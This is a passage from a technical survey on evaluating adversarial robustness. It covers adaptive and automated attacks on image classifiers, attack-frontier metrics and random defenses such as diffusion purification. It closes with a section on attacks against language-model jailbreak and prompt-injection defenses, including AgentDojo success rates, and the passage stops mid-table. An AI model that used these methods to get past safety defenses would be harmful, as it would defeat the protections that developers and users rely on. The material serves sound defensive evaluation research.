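The simplified model in the fourth row differs from the real one in how it combines the layers. The real model rescales the scores from each layer and then takes the third-highest score for each class, so the gradient flows through only a few of the scores at a time. Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with a plain average, attacked the averaged model, and tested the resulting images on the real one. As with the neural ODE, leaving a component out of the search produced a stronger attack on the complete defense than attacking it directly.

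These figures come from successively better versions of one attack, so the differences between rows are not marginal drops in a cascade. They still show that a small drop at one step can be followed by a much larger one. On CIFAR-10, averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy by 5 points, and ordinary tuning then lowered it by another 16. With only 100 images, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the total fall of about 50 points is far larger than that uncertainty.

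The same evaluation also had an error that made the attack look stronger than it was. In a first version of the paper, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate script that is independent of the attack code. The best known accuracy is an upper bound on robustness only if someone has checked that the altered images stay within the limit. Mistakes are more likely in an adaptive attack, written by one person for one purpose, than in a program that hundreds of people have used.

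### Searching for the adaptive attack automatically

Adaptive attacks tend to reuse the same techniques. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues presented a program that searches over these techniques. It chooses the attack algorithm and its settings, the loss function, and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or using BPDA on it.

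The program first tries each possible change to the network with APGD-CE and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. Then it greedily builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for its success on the images where the earlier attacks failed. To save time, it tests 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one candidate remains.

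Yao and colleagues compared a search for attacks with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the search found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, and the attacks the search found typically took half as long to run. On the five adversarially trained models from RobustBench among the 24, the search changed robust accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.02 points.

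Yao and colleagues isolated the effect of masking by adding the same extra defense to two networks. The defense compresses the image as a JPEG file and distorts the output probabilities. On a weak network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.15% to 15.27%, but the search removed the distorting layer and brought the figure back to 5.24%. On a network that was already robust, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 60.04% to 60.72%, and the search returned it to 60.04%. The defense added essentially no robustness to either network.

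The search can also stop too early. Yao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all at a perturbation limit of 4/255. AutoAttack left robust accuracy at 64.91%, and the search, which allowed each attack at most a few seconds per image, left it at 63.56%. When they raised the time limit to 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. Without that longer run, a tester would naturally have taken the first two figures as confirmation of each other. The stronger attack took 38 hours to run, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack.

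Sequence length also mattered for a defense by Stutz and colleagues that rejects inputs it is unsure about. AutoAttack left 77.64% robust accuracy, a sequence of three attacks left 39.54%, and a sequence of eight left 26.87%. Stutz and colleagues had reached 31.6% with their own attacks, so the automated search beat them only when it could use more than its usual three attacks.

Yao and colleagues concede that their program can only combine known techniques, and that people will still have to invent new ones. Language models may take over some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent built on a language model could break published defenses without help. The best agent broke 75% of the exercise-style defenses in the benchmark but only 13% of the real ones, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Those results date from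 March 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming and research, so the results probably understate what such an agent can do now.

### What do the models with large gaps have in common?

The models with the five largest gaps on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard all have an added or altered component: a new activation function, a new block, an operator inserted after training, or a second network. The small gaps all come from models whose developers changed only the training, the data or the size of an ordinary network. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests, and suggest that a new type of defense usually needs a new attack but a better training procedure does not.

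A component added to a network can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. If it makes the network's output flat or jagged as the image changes, the gradient attacks do worse even when the decision boundary has hardly moved. Croce and Hein tested the cascade mostly on networks made of ordinary layers, which rarely have this effect on its attacks.

Part of the split may come from researchers giving the two kinds of model unequal attention. Researchers enjoy breaking new ideas, and few would spend weeks attacking a slightly larger WideResNet. The automated search of Yao and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, because it treated both kinds the same way and still found large gaps only for the defenses built on new ideas. But every attack it found on the adversarially trained models was a variation on APGD, so the search would also have missed a weakness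 that APGD can't exploit.

The split also has exceptions on both sides. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the robustness literature, describes work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can produce masked gradients under some training settings. Most of the MNIST networks that resisted gradient attacks were also adversarially trained. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradient masking in a small network that reads marks on ballots. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so every attack should reduce accuracy to zero, but one iterative attack with the cross-entropy loss still left 16%. APGD also performed poorly on this network until the researchers changed its loss.

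An added component does not always mean a large gap. Adaptive smoothing, which combines networks, ranks eighth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 68.06% in both columns. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One, based on an older compression model, collapsed under attacks adapted to it. Others, which reconstruct images more realistically, lost little accuracy. Attacks that used their true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected when nothing hides the gradient. At the larger limit of 16/255, an approximated gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, which suggests some gradient masking at that limit.

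Looking for a step that has no gradient does not reliably tell the two groups apart. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a fully differentiable model, an ordinary classifier with a small convolutional network in front of it. The neural ODE block is also differentiable.

Developers of new defenses often offer a different kind of reassurance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its new activation function doesn't mask gradients, mainly because attacks succeed more often with more iterations and larger perturbation limits, and because Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. Both results would be expected from a model without masking.

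Gradient attacks can also outperform Square Attack on a model with moderate gradient masking. Square Attack is 7 to 9 points weaker than APGD-T on the CIFAR-10 models of Carmon and Mądry, so if a new component weakened the gradient attacks by 3 points, they would still be well ahead. The known gaps for MeanSparse are between 2 and 3.2 points. The cascade that left the larger MeanSparse network at 75.28% on CIFAR-10 included Square Attack, which missed 218 images that APGD could break with a repaired gradient. Comparing Square Attack with the gradient attacks can expose masking as severe as that of k-winners-take-all, but for a new activation function, APGD with a smooth substitute for that function on the backward pass is a more informative test.

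## Which attacks should be run, and with what budget?

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack uses most of its queries on its last two attacks, which break almost no further inputs. Because this division is fixed, testers can't sensibly shorten the run when they have little time or strengthen it when they have more. Since 2021, several groups have written programs that choose the attacks and divide the queries among them.

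### Searching for a chain of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the best chain of attacks, in which each attack starts from the image the previous one produced. For each position in the chain, the search picked an attack, one of eight perturbation limits and one of eight step counts. Their L-infinity pool held six attacks and a "do nothing" option, so there were (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible chains of three.

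A genetic algorithm searches the possible chains of attacks. It keeps a population of chains, recombines and mutates them, and scores each by the number of images it breaks, minus a penalty for every gradient step. The search used 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network, and took about three GPU-days. The winning chain ran MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and then an attack with the CW loss for 125. In the final test, an image also counts as broken if a shortened version of the chain breaks it.

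On seven CIFAR-10 defenses, this single chain lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 points more than AutoAttack did, using 800 gradient computations per image instead of 4,850. Repeating the search for each defense lowered robust accuracy by about another 0.1 points on average.

Chaining accounts for some of the gain. Mao and colleagues also searched for the best set of attacks to run separately, and with the same amount of computation, that set left accuracy 0.20 to 0.86 points higher than the chain did. Chaining had a far larger effect in a contest with no limit on how much an attack could change an image. Two defenses there classified at least 95% of the images correctly under each single attack, but only 7.9% and 4.0% under a chain. Part of that drop must come from the lack of a limit, because a chain that applies fog twice and then adds noise changes the image more than any one of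 those steps does.

### Paying by the iteration

Liu, Peng and Tang dropped the chaining and replaced the genetic search with a greedy rule. Their program, AutoAE, starts with no attacks. For every attack a in the pool and every allowed number of iterations t, it computes

gain = [ Q(E + (a, t)) − Q(E) ] / t

where E is the ensemble so far and Q is the share of images that an ensemble breaks. It adds the pair with the largest gain and repeats. An attack that breaks 30 new images in 32 iterations therefore goes in before one that breaks 60 in 500. The program stops when no pair breaks anything new or when the total would pass 1,000 iterations. If it has picked the same attack twice, it deletes the shorter run.

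Liu, Peng and Tang gave the program 11 attacks, 5,000 training images and two older networks. They chose networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards to see whether ensembles built on weak defenses would work on stronger ones. The program stopped after seven rounds for L-infinity, with four attacks left after deletions, and after five rounds for L2, with three left. Building the ensembles took about half as much GPU time as the search by Mao and colleagues.

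They then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 RobustBench defenses. Robust accuracy was never higher than under AutoAttack, and on 29 defenses it was below the lowest figure known at the time. Most of the improvements were tiny. On 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks tested under an L-infinity limit, the ensemble beat AutoAttack by at most 0.17 points. On the five ImageNet networks, it gained 0.18 to 1.44 points. Mao and colleagues also gained more on ImageNet, about 2 points under the L-infinity limit, and pointed to its larger images and many more classes as possible reasons.

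One of AutoAE's results is hard to believe. When Liu, Peng and Tang built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 network, it left 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 66.53% for the general ensemble. The special ensemble used four ordinary attacks with 664 iterations in total, and other researchers have run similar attacks for much longer on similar networks without finding anything like a 20-point gap. RobustBench still listed 66.56% as the best known figure for this network in April 2026. Unless a separate check of the altered images confirms it, the 46.3% is probably a mistake.

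### Giving up on hard images

Both programs give every surviving image the same number of iterations. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argued in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that this wastes iterations on images that won't break. Their method, A³, restarts a single PGD-style attack many times, with better starting points and fewer images each time.

The attack chooses a starting point by taking a few large steps that push the network's logits in a direction given by one number per class. An older method drew these numbers at random. Liu, Cheng and colleagues ran it on 11 defended networks and found that the successful directions were not evenly spread. On some networks they lowered the correct class's logit, as expected, but on others they raised it, possibly because of gradient masking. A³ uses its first restart to measure this bias for each network,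 then draws most later directions to match it.

At the start of each restart, A³ also sorts the images by their CW loss and drops those with the lowest. The share it drops grows by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get longer runs, up to 50 iterations per restart instead of 25.

A³ reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 47 networks, by about 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, A³ used about 610 queries per test image, compared with 5,880 for AutoAttack.

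Dropping images can only raise the reported accuracy, because an image the attack drops counts as robust. To show that little is lost, Liu, Cheng and colleagues attacked five networks for 2,000 iterations and labeled every image that survived as hard. The images that did break had moved toward the top of the loss ranking during the attack, often into the top 5%. But the surviving images are only known to be hard for this attack. If gradients don't lead to an image's adversarial example, the image's loss stays low, so A³ drops it early and the check also labels it hard.

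This matters most for models with misleading gradients. On M4, the network with k-winners-take-all activations, Square Attack broke 45% of the images that had survived three gradient attacks. A³ has no gradient-free attack to recover images it has wrongly dropped.

A³ also saves less computation where gradient attacks work poorly. On a network trained with a method called Interpolation, robust accuracy was 66.72% under 100 iterations of PGD, 36.45% under AutoAttack and 36.21% under A³. But A³ used nearly three times as many forward passes as it did on the Carmon network, and only about a third fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

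### Where the returns run out

The table gives robust accuracy under each method for the seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that appear in the tests of all three. The chains in the third column come from a separate search for each network.

| Network | AutoAttack | Composite chain | AutoAE | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.83% | 65.78% |
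| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.80% | 62.77% | 62.79% | 62.70% |
| Wu and colleagues | 60.04% | 60.04% | 60.00% | 59.98% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.38% | 59.38% | 59.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 56.83% | 56.82% | 56.76% |
| Wang and colleagues | 56.29% | 56.29% | 56.20% | 56.20% |
| Pang and colleagues | 53.74% | 53.75% | 53.68% | 53.67% |

None of the three beat AutoAttack by more than 0.15 points, and their results were within 0.09 points of one another on each network. For networks like these, the choice of method hardly affects the result, though some methods need several times as much compute as others. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods rely on closely related gradient attacks and could all fail on the same images.

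### From one epsilon to the whole curve

These programs all count successes at a single epsilon. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that measure robustness at every epsilon at once, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change, as FAB does. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor, Roli and colleagues, also does this, reducing the allowed distance after a success and increasing it after a failure during the search. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD in the same way, so one run replaces many runs at different epsilons.

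Each attack returns a distance d(x) for each input x, and the robust accuracy at any epsilon is then

ρ(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ d(xᵢ) > ε ]

Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. The distance an attack finds is never smaller than the true minimum, so the whole curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, just as a measurement at a single ε is.

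Ranking defenses at a single value of ε can mislead. Scionis and colleagues ranked the same defenses with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses, 17 moved by at least five places under L2 perturbations, and all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two under L-infinity perturbations.

### The attack frontier and the optimality index

To build the attack frontier, a tester runs every attack in a pool on every input and plots a curve from the smallest distance found for each input. Like a cascade's final figure, the curve reflects the worst case for each input, but it covers every epsilon at once.

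Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, introduced this reference curve to compare attacks with one another. They scored each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier, and Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). Let A(a) be the area under attack a's curve, A* the area under the frontier, and ε_min the smallest epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε_min. Then

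AOI(a) = [ ρ(0) · ε_min − A(a) ] / [ ρ(0) · ε_min − A* ]

ρ(0) · ε_min is the area that would remain if no attack succeeded. The index is therefore the area the attack removes divided by the area the best combination removes.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and the smallest distances that any attack found for them are 2, 4 and 6, so ε_min is 6. These distances are below ε_min by 4, 2 and 0, a total of 6. One attack found distances of 2, 5 and 8. The first two are below ε_min by 4 and 1, and the third counts as 0 because it is above ε_min, so the total is 5. The attack's index is 5/6, or 83%.

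The index depends on the hardest input in the test set. If the set also contains an input that every attack breaks only at a distance of 20, ε_min becomes 20. The same attack now saves 18 + 15 + 12 = 45 units out of 48, and its index rises to 94%, although it did no better on the first three inputs. Values close to 100% are therefore common, and one point of the index is not equivalent to one point of robust accuracy.

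Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. No attack reached 100%. The best average on CIFAR-10 was 97.6% under L-infinity limits, for the targeted version of APGD, and 93.2% under L1 limits, which restrict the sum of the absolute changes.

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in their results than two different attacks, so a tester who picks the right attack can still get a weak result from its default settings. Under L1 limits on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. That library runs five random starts by default, so it used up its queries before trying small distances. On ImageNet under L-infinity limits, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library that uses the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy scored 97.0%.

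### Spending 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries

Scionis and colleagues used the index to decide how to spend a query budget. Their pool contained seven attacks. Each could run without a target, against each of the nine most likely wrong classes, or from five random starting points, with up to 1,000 queries per run. The program starts with every run at zero. At each step it considers raising one run from its current q queries to a higher level q′, in multiples of 100, and computes

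gain = (increase in the average AOI) / (q′ − q)

A greedy search makes the change with the largest gain and repeats until the budget is used up. Unlike AutoAE, it can extend an existing run by running only the extra queries, because the larger ensembles contain the smaller ones. A tester can therefore stop at 4,000 queries and continue the same evaluation later.

The researchers built the ensembles on 17 adversarially trained networks and tested them on 13 held-out ones, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. The average index on the held-out networks stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the training networks, so the ensembles did not depend much on the particular networks used to build them.

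The table shows the average index on the 13 held-out networks. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of epsilon and joined the points with straight lines, which makes its index approximate.

| Limit | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.61% | 98.94% |
| L2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.36% | 99.56% |
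| L-infinity | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.47% | 99.57% |

Between the smallest and the largest budget, the index rises by 1.12 points for L1 (before rounding), 0.73 for L2 and 0.28 for L-infinity. Most of the increase comes from the first 4,000 extra queries. Under L1 limits, these add 0.78 points and the next 4,000 add 0.33. Scionis and colleagues think the L-infinity gains are small because researchers have worked on that limit the most and its attacks are close to saturation even with few queries.

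### At the usual epsilon

The ensembles do less well at the single epsilon that leaderboards use. With 12,000 queries, they equaled or beat AutoAttack on 28 of the 39 combinations of held-out network and norm: all 13 networks under L2, 10 under L1, and only 5 under L-infinity. Four of those five were ties, and on the fifth the ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 57.4%, against AutoAttack's 57.6%.

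AutoAttack also used fewer queries under L-infinity limits, at most 6,691 per image on the held-out networks. It is still the better choice of the two for someone who needs one L-infinity figure at the standard limit.

Scionis and colleagues point out that they tuned the ensembles for the whole curve, which puts the ensembles at a disadvantage at any single point. The choice of attacks may matter too. Under L-infinity limits, the largest ensemble uses only 100 of its 12,000 queries on targeted runs, although the targeted APGD-T finds most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack adds after its first stage. Under L2 limits, the largest ensemble uses 4,700 queries on targeted runs.

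The L2 result comes from 13 held-out networks that had all been trained to resist L-infinity changes or changes to a few pixels, not L2 changes. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy under the L2 limit and the ensemble left 15.5%. The five networks trained against L2 changes, one of them against L1 and L-infinity changes as well, were all in the training group, and on those AutoAttack and the ensemble differed by at most 0.1 points. The ensembles are therefore most useful for testing how a network holds up under a limit it was not trained for. The 4,000-query version already matched or beat AutoAttack's L2 figure on all 13 held-out networks.

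### Rejecting a candidate early

More queries can only lower a model's curve, so a tester can sometimes drop a candidate before finishing its evaluation. Suppose model A has been through the full 12,000 queries, and the tester runs the 4,000-query ensemble on a new model B, using the same images and norm. If B's curve is already below A's at every epsilon, the remaining 8,000 queries can't raise it, so the tester can drop B and save two thirds of its query budget. If the curves are close or cross, the tester continues the same run.

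In Scionis and colleagues' example, the candidate had 36.0% robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity limit after 4,000 queries, and its fully tested rival had 66.7%. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary cascade at one epsilon. If the first attack lowers a candidate's accuracy below the rival's final figure, the later attacks can't change the order.

The argument works only in one direction. A candidate that looks better after 4,000 queries may just need more of them.

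It also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Scionis and colleagues draw. They write that the rejected model is less robust than its rival at every perturbation size, but the rival's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack could lower it and reverse the ranking. That is very unlikely when two conventional networks are 30 points apart, but it can happen when the gap is small and the rival is unusual. Under AutoAttack, the largest MeanSparse network looked more robust than the plain network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Applying the rule to that pair would have eliminated the plain network, but APGD with BPDA later reduced the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy below the plain network's. The rule is safest when the fully tested model has no added component that could hide its gradients.

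### What the frontier can't show

The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, which is the first of three limitations Scionis and colleagues state. If every attack in the pool fails on the same inputs, the frontier is too high, but each attack still scores well because the index compares it with the others. A mild case occurred on one of their ImageNet networks. Under L-infinity limits, the 12,000-query ensemble had an index of 99.37%, but at the usual epsilon it left 33.1% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 32.2% with about 3,200 queries.

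The second limitation makes the first much worse for some defenses. The pool contains only gradient attacks, so it can't give a reliable figure for a model that hides its gradients. On M4, the standard cascade's three gradient attacks would together have scored perfectly against a frontier built from those same attacks, although Square Attack could still break many more images. The good results on held-out networks don't address this problem, because all 30 networks were adversarially trained. Scionis and colleagues note that black-box attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each input.

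Their third limitation is the computation needed to build the ensembles. Every attack has to run at full length on every reference network before the program can choose among them. Under L-infinity limits, this takes roughly 60,000 queries per image, five times the largest budget. The researchers do this once and publish the ensembles, but anyone who adds an attack must run it on all the reference networks.

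### A fixed standard or a tuned ensemble?

AutoAttack's main advantage is that it runs the same attacks with the same settings on every defense. Without that consistency, robust accuracies from different papers are not comparable, and a small difference between two defenses means little if one faced a longer search. Mao and colleagues ran a new search for each defense in some of their tests, which finds more adversarial examples but makes the results a poor basis for ranking defenses.

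Developers can also adapt their defenses to a fixed test, deliberately or not. RobustBench gives this as its reason for inviting outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. These submissions can change how defenses rank. On the CIFAR-100 page, a plain network ranks above its MeanSparse version, even though the MeanSparse version has higher accuracy under AutoAttack alone.

A program tuned the ensembles by Liu, Peng and Tang and by Scionis and colleagues on reference networks, and each ensemble then runs unchanged on every new model. They can serve as a standard as long as everyone uses the same version. Unlike the search by Yao and colleagues, which can remove a layer or apply BPDA, these ensembles cannot alter the model under attack. A defense with a new component therefore needs that kind of search, however many queries the standard ensemble gets.

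A tester can run the fixed cascade first, which gives a figure that others can compare with their own, and then run a tuned ensemble on only the images that survive, which limits the extra computation. The ensemble lowers the figure further if it breaks any of those images, and the difference between the two figures is its marginal drop.

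## What changes when the model or the test of success is random?

A cascade drops an input after a single mistake, which is safe only if the model would make the same mistake again. But some classifiers add new random noise on each run, and language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones. With these models, an altered input causes a mistake with some probability, and a single mistake doesn't show whether that probability is 2% or 98%.

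Dropping an input after one mistake can therefore credit an attack with failures that it didn't cause. Suppose a random classifier gets an image right 98% of the time, no matter how the attacker changes it within epsilon. An attack that checks the model's answer at each of 100 steps and stops at the first mistake has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of counting the image as broken. Submitting the unaltered image 100 times would give the same chance. If the test set held many such images, every further attack would show a large marginal drop, and robust accuracy would keep falling as long as the tester added attacks.

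### Averaging over the randomness

Randomness also gets in the attacker's way, because a gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs on the same image. If T is the random step and f is the rest of the network, the attack follows

∇E[ L(f(T(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/H) · Σₕ ∇L(f(Tₕ(x)), y)

where T₁, …, T_H are separate random draws. More draws give a steadier direction, but each step then takes H times as much computation.

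AutoAttack's version for random models uses 20 draws per step. It runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the untargeted DLR loss. Square Attack keeps a new square only if it lowers the loss on average over 20 forward passes. Because this averaging takes longer, Square Attack stops after 1,000 steps instead of 5,000.

Croce and Hein left FAB out of this version because its images lie on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the mistake. When they tried FAB on two random variants of a network by Grathwohl and colleagues, it left about 63% accuracy, while APGD-CE left between 9% and 12%. This only weakly supports their explanation, because FAB also left 66% on a third variant with almost no randomness.

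### A drop that comes from choosing

One of the random defenses in the 2020 tests was En₅RN, a 2019 network by Wang and colleagues. It classified 82.39% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with no attack, 48.81% under APGD-CE and 49.37% under APGD with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein reported 45.56% under all the attacks together, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over five runs.

The 3.25-point gain from combining attacks may be overstated, even though its measured error is small. For each image, Croce and Hein kept the attack that did better on average over the five runs, and the lower of two noisy averages tends to be too low, even if the attacks are equally good.

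Suppose the model's true accuracy on an image is 50% under each of two attacks. Let X and Y be the numbers of correct answers in five runs under each attack. The smaller number is (X + Y − |X − Y|)/2. On average, X + Y is 5 and |X − Y| is 1.23, so the smaller number averages 1.88 out of 5, or 38%. The second attack adds nothing, but it appears to lower accuracy by 12 points. With four such attacks, the apparent accuracy would be 28%. With two attacks and 50 runs each, it would be 46%.

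Selection lowers the average of all five runs, so the standard deviation doesn't directly reveal the drop, but it does show roughly how many images are uncertain. If images vary independently, one with a 50% chance of a correct answer adds 0.25 to the variance of the number of correct answers. For En₅RN, a standard deviation of 0.20 points is 20 images, so the variance is 400, which is what 1,600 such images would produce. Selection would remove about 12% of those, or 2 points of accuracy. The table gives the same estimate for three other defenses from the 2020 tests.

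| Random defense | Best attack alone | Combined | Gain | Spread over five runs | Gain that selection alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En₅RN | 48.81% | 45.56% | 3.25 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 30.1% | 26.3% | 3.8 | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary training | 21.5% | 18.2% | 3.3 | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-10 | 11.69% | 9.92% | 1.77 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

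These estimates are crude, because a spread measured over five runs can easily be off by half and the calculation assumes that an image is equally uncertain under both attacks. Still, selection could explain nearly all of the gain on the two networks by Yang and colleagues, which Croce and Hein tested on only 1,000 images. It explains almost none of the gain on JEM-10, so the attacks there do break different images.

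The remedy is to choose the attack for each image on one set of runs and measure accuracy on a new set. In the coin-flip example, the new runs give 50% on average, whichever attack the tester chose. Choosing the wrong attack can only make the measured accuracy too high, so apart from sampling error it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The extra runs need only forward passes on images the tester has already made.

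### Diffusion purification and the number of draws

Diffusion-based purification puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The defense adds random noise to each incoming image and then removes it step by step, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. The best-known example is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Each purification uses new noise, so the same image can get different labels. The tester therefore has to choose how many noise draws to average for each gradient and how many to use when scoring the final image.

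A few draws are often enough for gradients, but once more draws stop helping, a more accurate gradient can still strengthen the attack. In the original DiffPure tests, robust accuracy under the L-infinity limit stopped falling at five draws. The developers had used an approximate gradient because storing every purification step takes too much memory. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient by storing less and recomputing steps when needed. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 71.29% in the original evaluation and 45.83% in theirs, which used 20 draws and 200 attack steps. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%, both within the spread between runs.

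In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested how the number of random draws used for scoring affects measured robust accuracy. They saved the altered images from each attack and classified them again with new random draws, averaging the network's scores over those draws. With a single draw, three repetitions of one attack on 60 images gave robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 5.36 points. With 50 draws, the standard deviation fell to 1.67 points, or one image.

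More draws also raised or lowered the average result, depending on the attack. The table shows robust accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images for two purification defenses. DiffAttack is an earlier method that uses approximate gradients.

| Defense | Attack | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Full gradient | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Purifier with discrete steps | Full gradient | 40.20% | 35.29% |
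| Purifier with discrete steps | DiffAttack | 64.70% | 67.65% |

Averaging over more draws makes the defense's usual answer more reliable. An image it classifies correctly on 70% of draws becomes almost always right, and one it classifies correctly on 30% becomes almost always wrong. More draws therefore raise accuracy under a weak attack, where most images are usually classified correctly, and lower it under a stronger one. On DiffPure, the full-gradient attack leads by about 10 points with one draw and 19 points with 50, so a single draw understates the difference by nearly half.

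Du and colleagues also warn against counting an image as broken at the first mistake during the attack. DiffAttack reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure, while Du and colleagues' scoring gives 61.57%. The figures come from different sets of images, so the counting method may not explain the whole difference.

### One draw, a majority or the worst of ten

The robust accuracy of a random defense depends on what counts as a failure. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, compared two definitions on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack with full gradients and ten purifications per check. DiffPure kept 17.19% robust accuracy when an image failed if any of the ten purifications led to a wrong label, and 39.45% when an image failed only if the majority label was wrong. They had earlier measured 48.05% with a single purification and only ten attack steps.

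Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed the strict definition in *DiffHammer*, arguing that a single evaluation understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. They set the limit at ten attempts because a login system, for example, might block someone after that many. Kassis and colleagues reply that spam and phishing filters often have no such limit, and that any random defense fails if the attacker can try often enough. They recommend that the defense itself use a majority vote.

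The 17.19% accuracy reflects up to 1,000 draws per image, not ten submissions of one image, because the attack runs for up to 100 steps, checks ten purifications at each step and stops at the first success. Some of these successes may be luck, as in the example with the 98% classifier. To measure how many are, a tester could submit the unaltered images equally often, or submit each saved image ten more times with new noise.

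Another approach removes the randomness from the test. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes attacks in a deterministic setting, where the attacker knows the random draws. It reports that the defenses relied on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and could not remove the attacker's changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a resulting robust accuracy of 16.8%. This figure shows how much the defense depends on the attacker not knowing the draws. It doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because real attackers usually can't know them. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic version of any defense that uses it.

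### Language models

With language models, the success test can be unreliable too. A tester can check an image classifier by comparing the predicted class with the correct one, but has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, often by using another model, called a judge. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests published in 2024, comes with such a judge.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some defend against jailbreaks, where a user tries to get answers the developer wants to prevent, and others against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads. They attacked the defenses using gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes new attempts, and a contest with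 more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense, rather than running a cascade. On one jailbreak defense, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of the HarmBench requests they used and the gradient attack on 96%. Without knowing how many requests both attacks succeeded on, we can't tell how many only one of them succeeded on, and the combined rate could be anywhere from 98% to 100%.

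The table shows part of their prompt-injection results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The fixed prompts come with the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard is a separate classifier that screens the input, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. The median number of queries includes only scenarios where the search succeeded.

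| Defense | Model | Success, fixed prompts | Success, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
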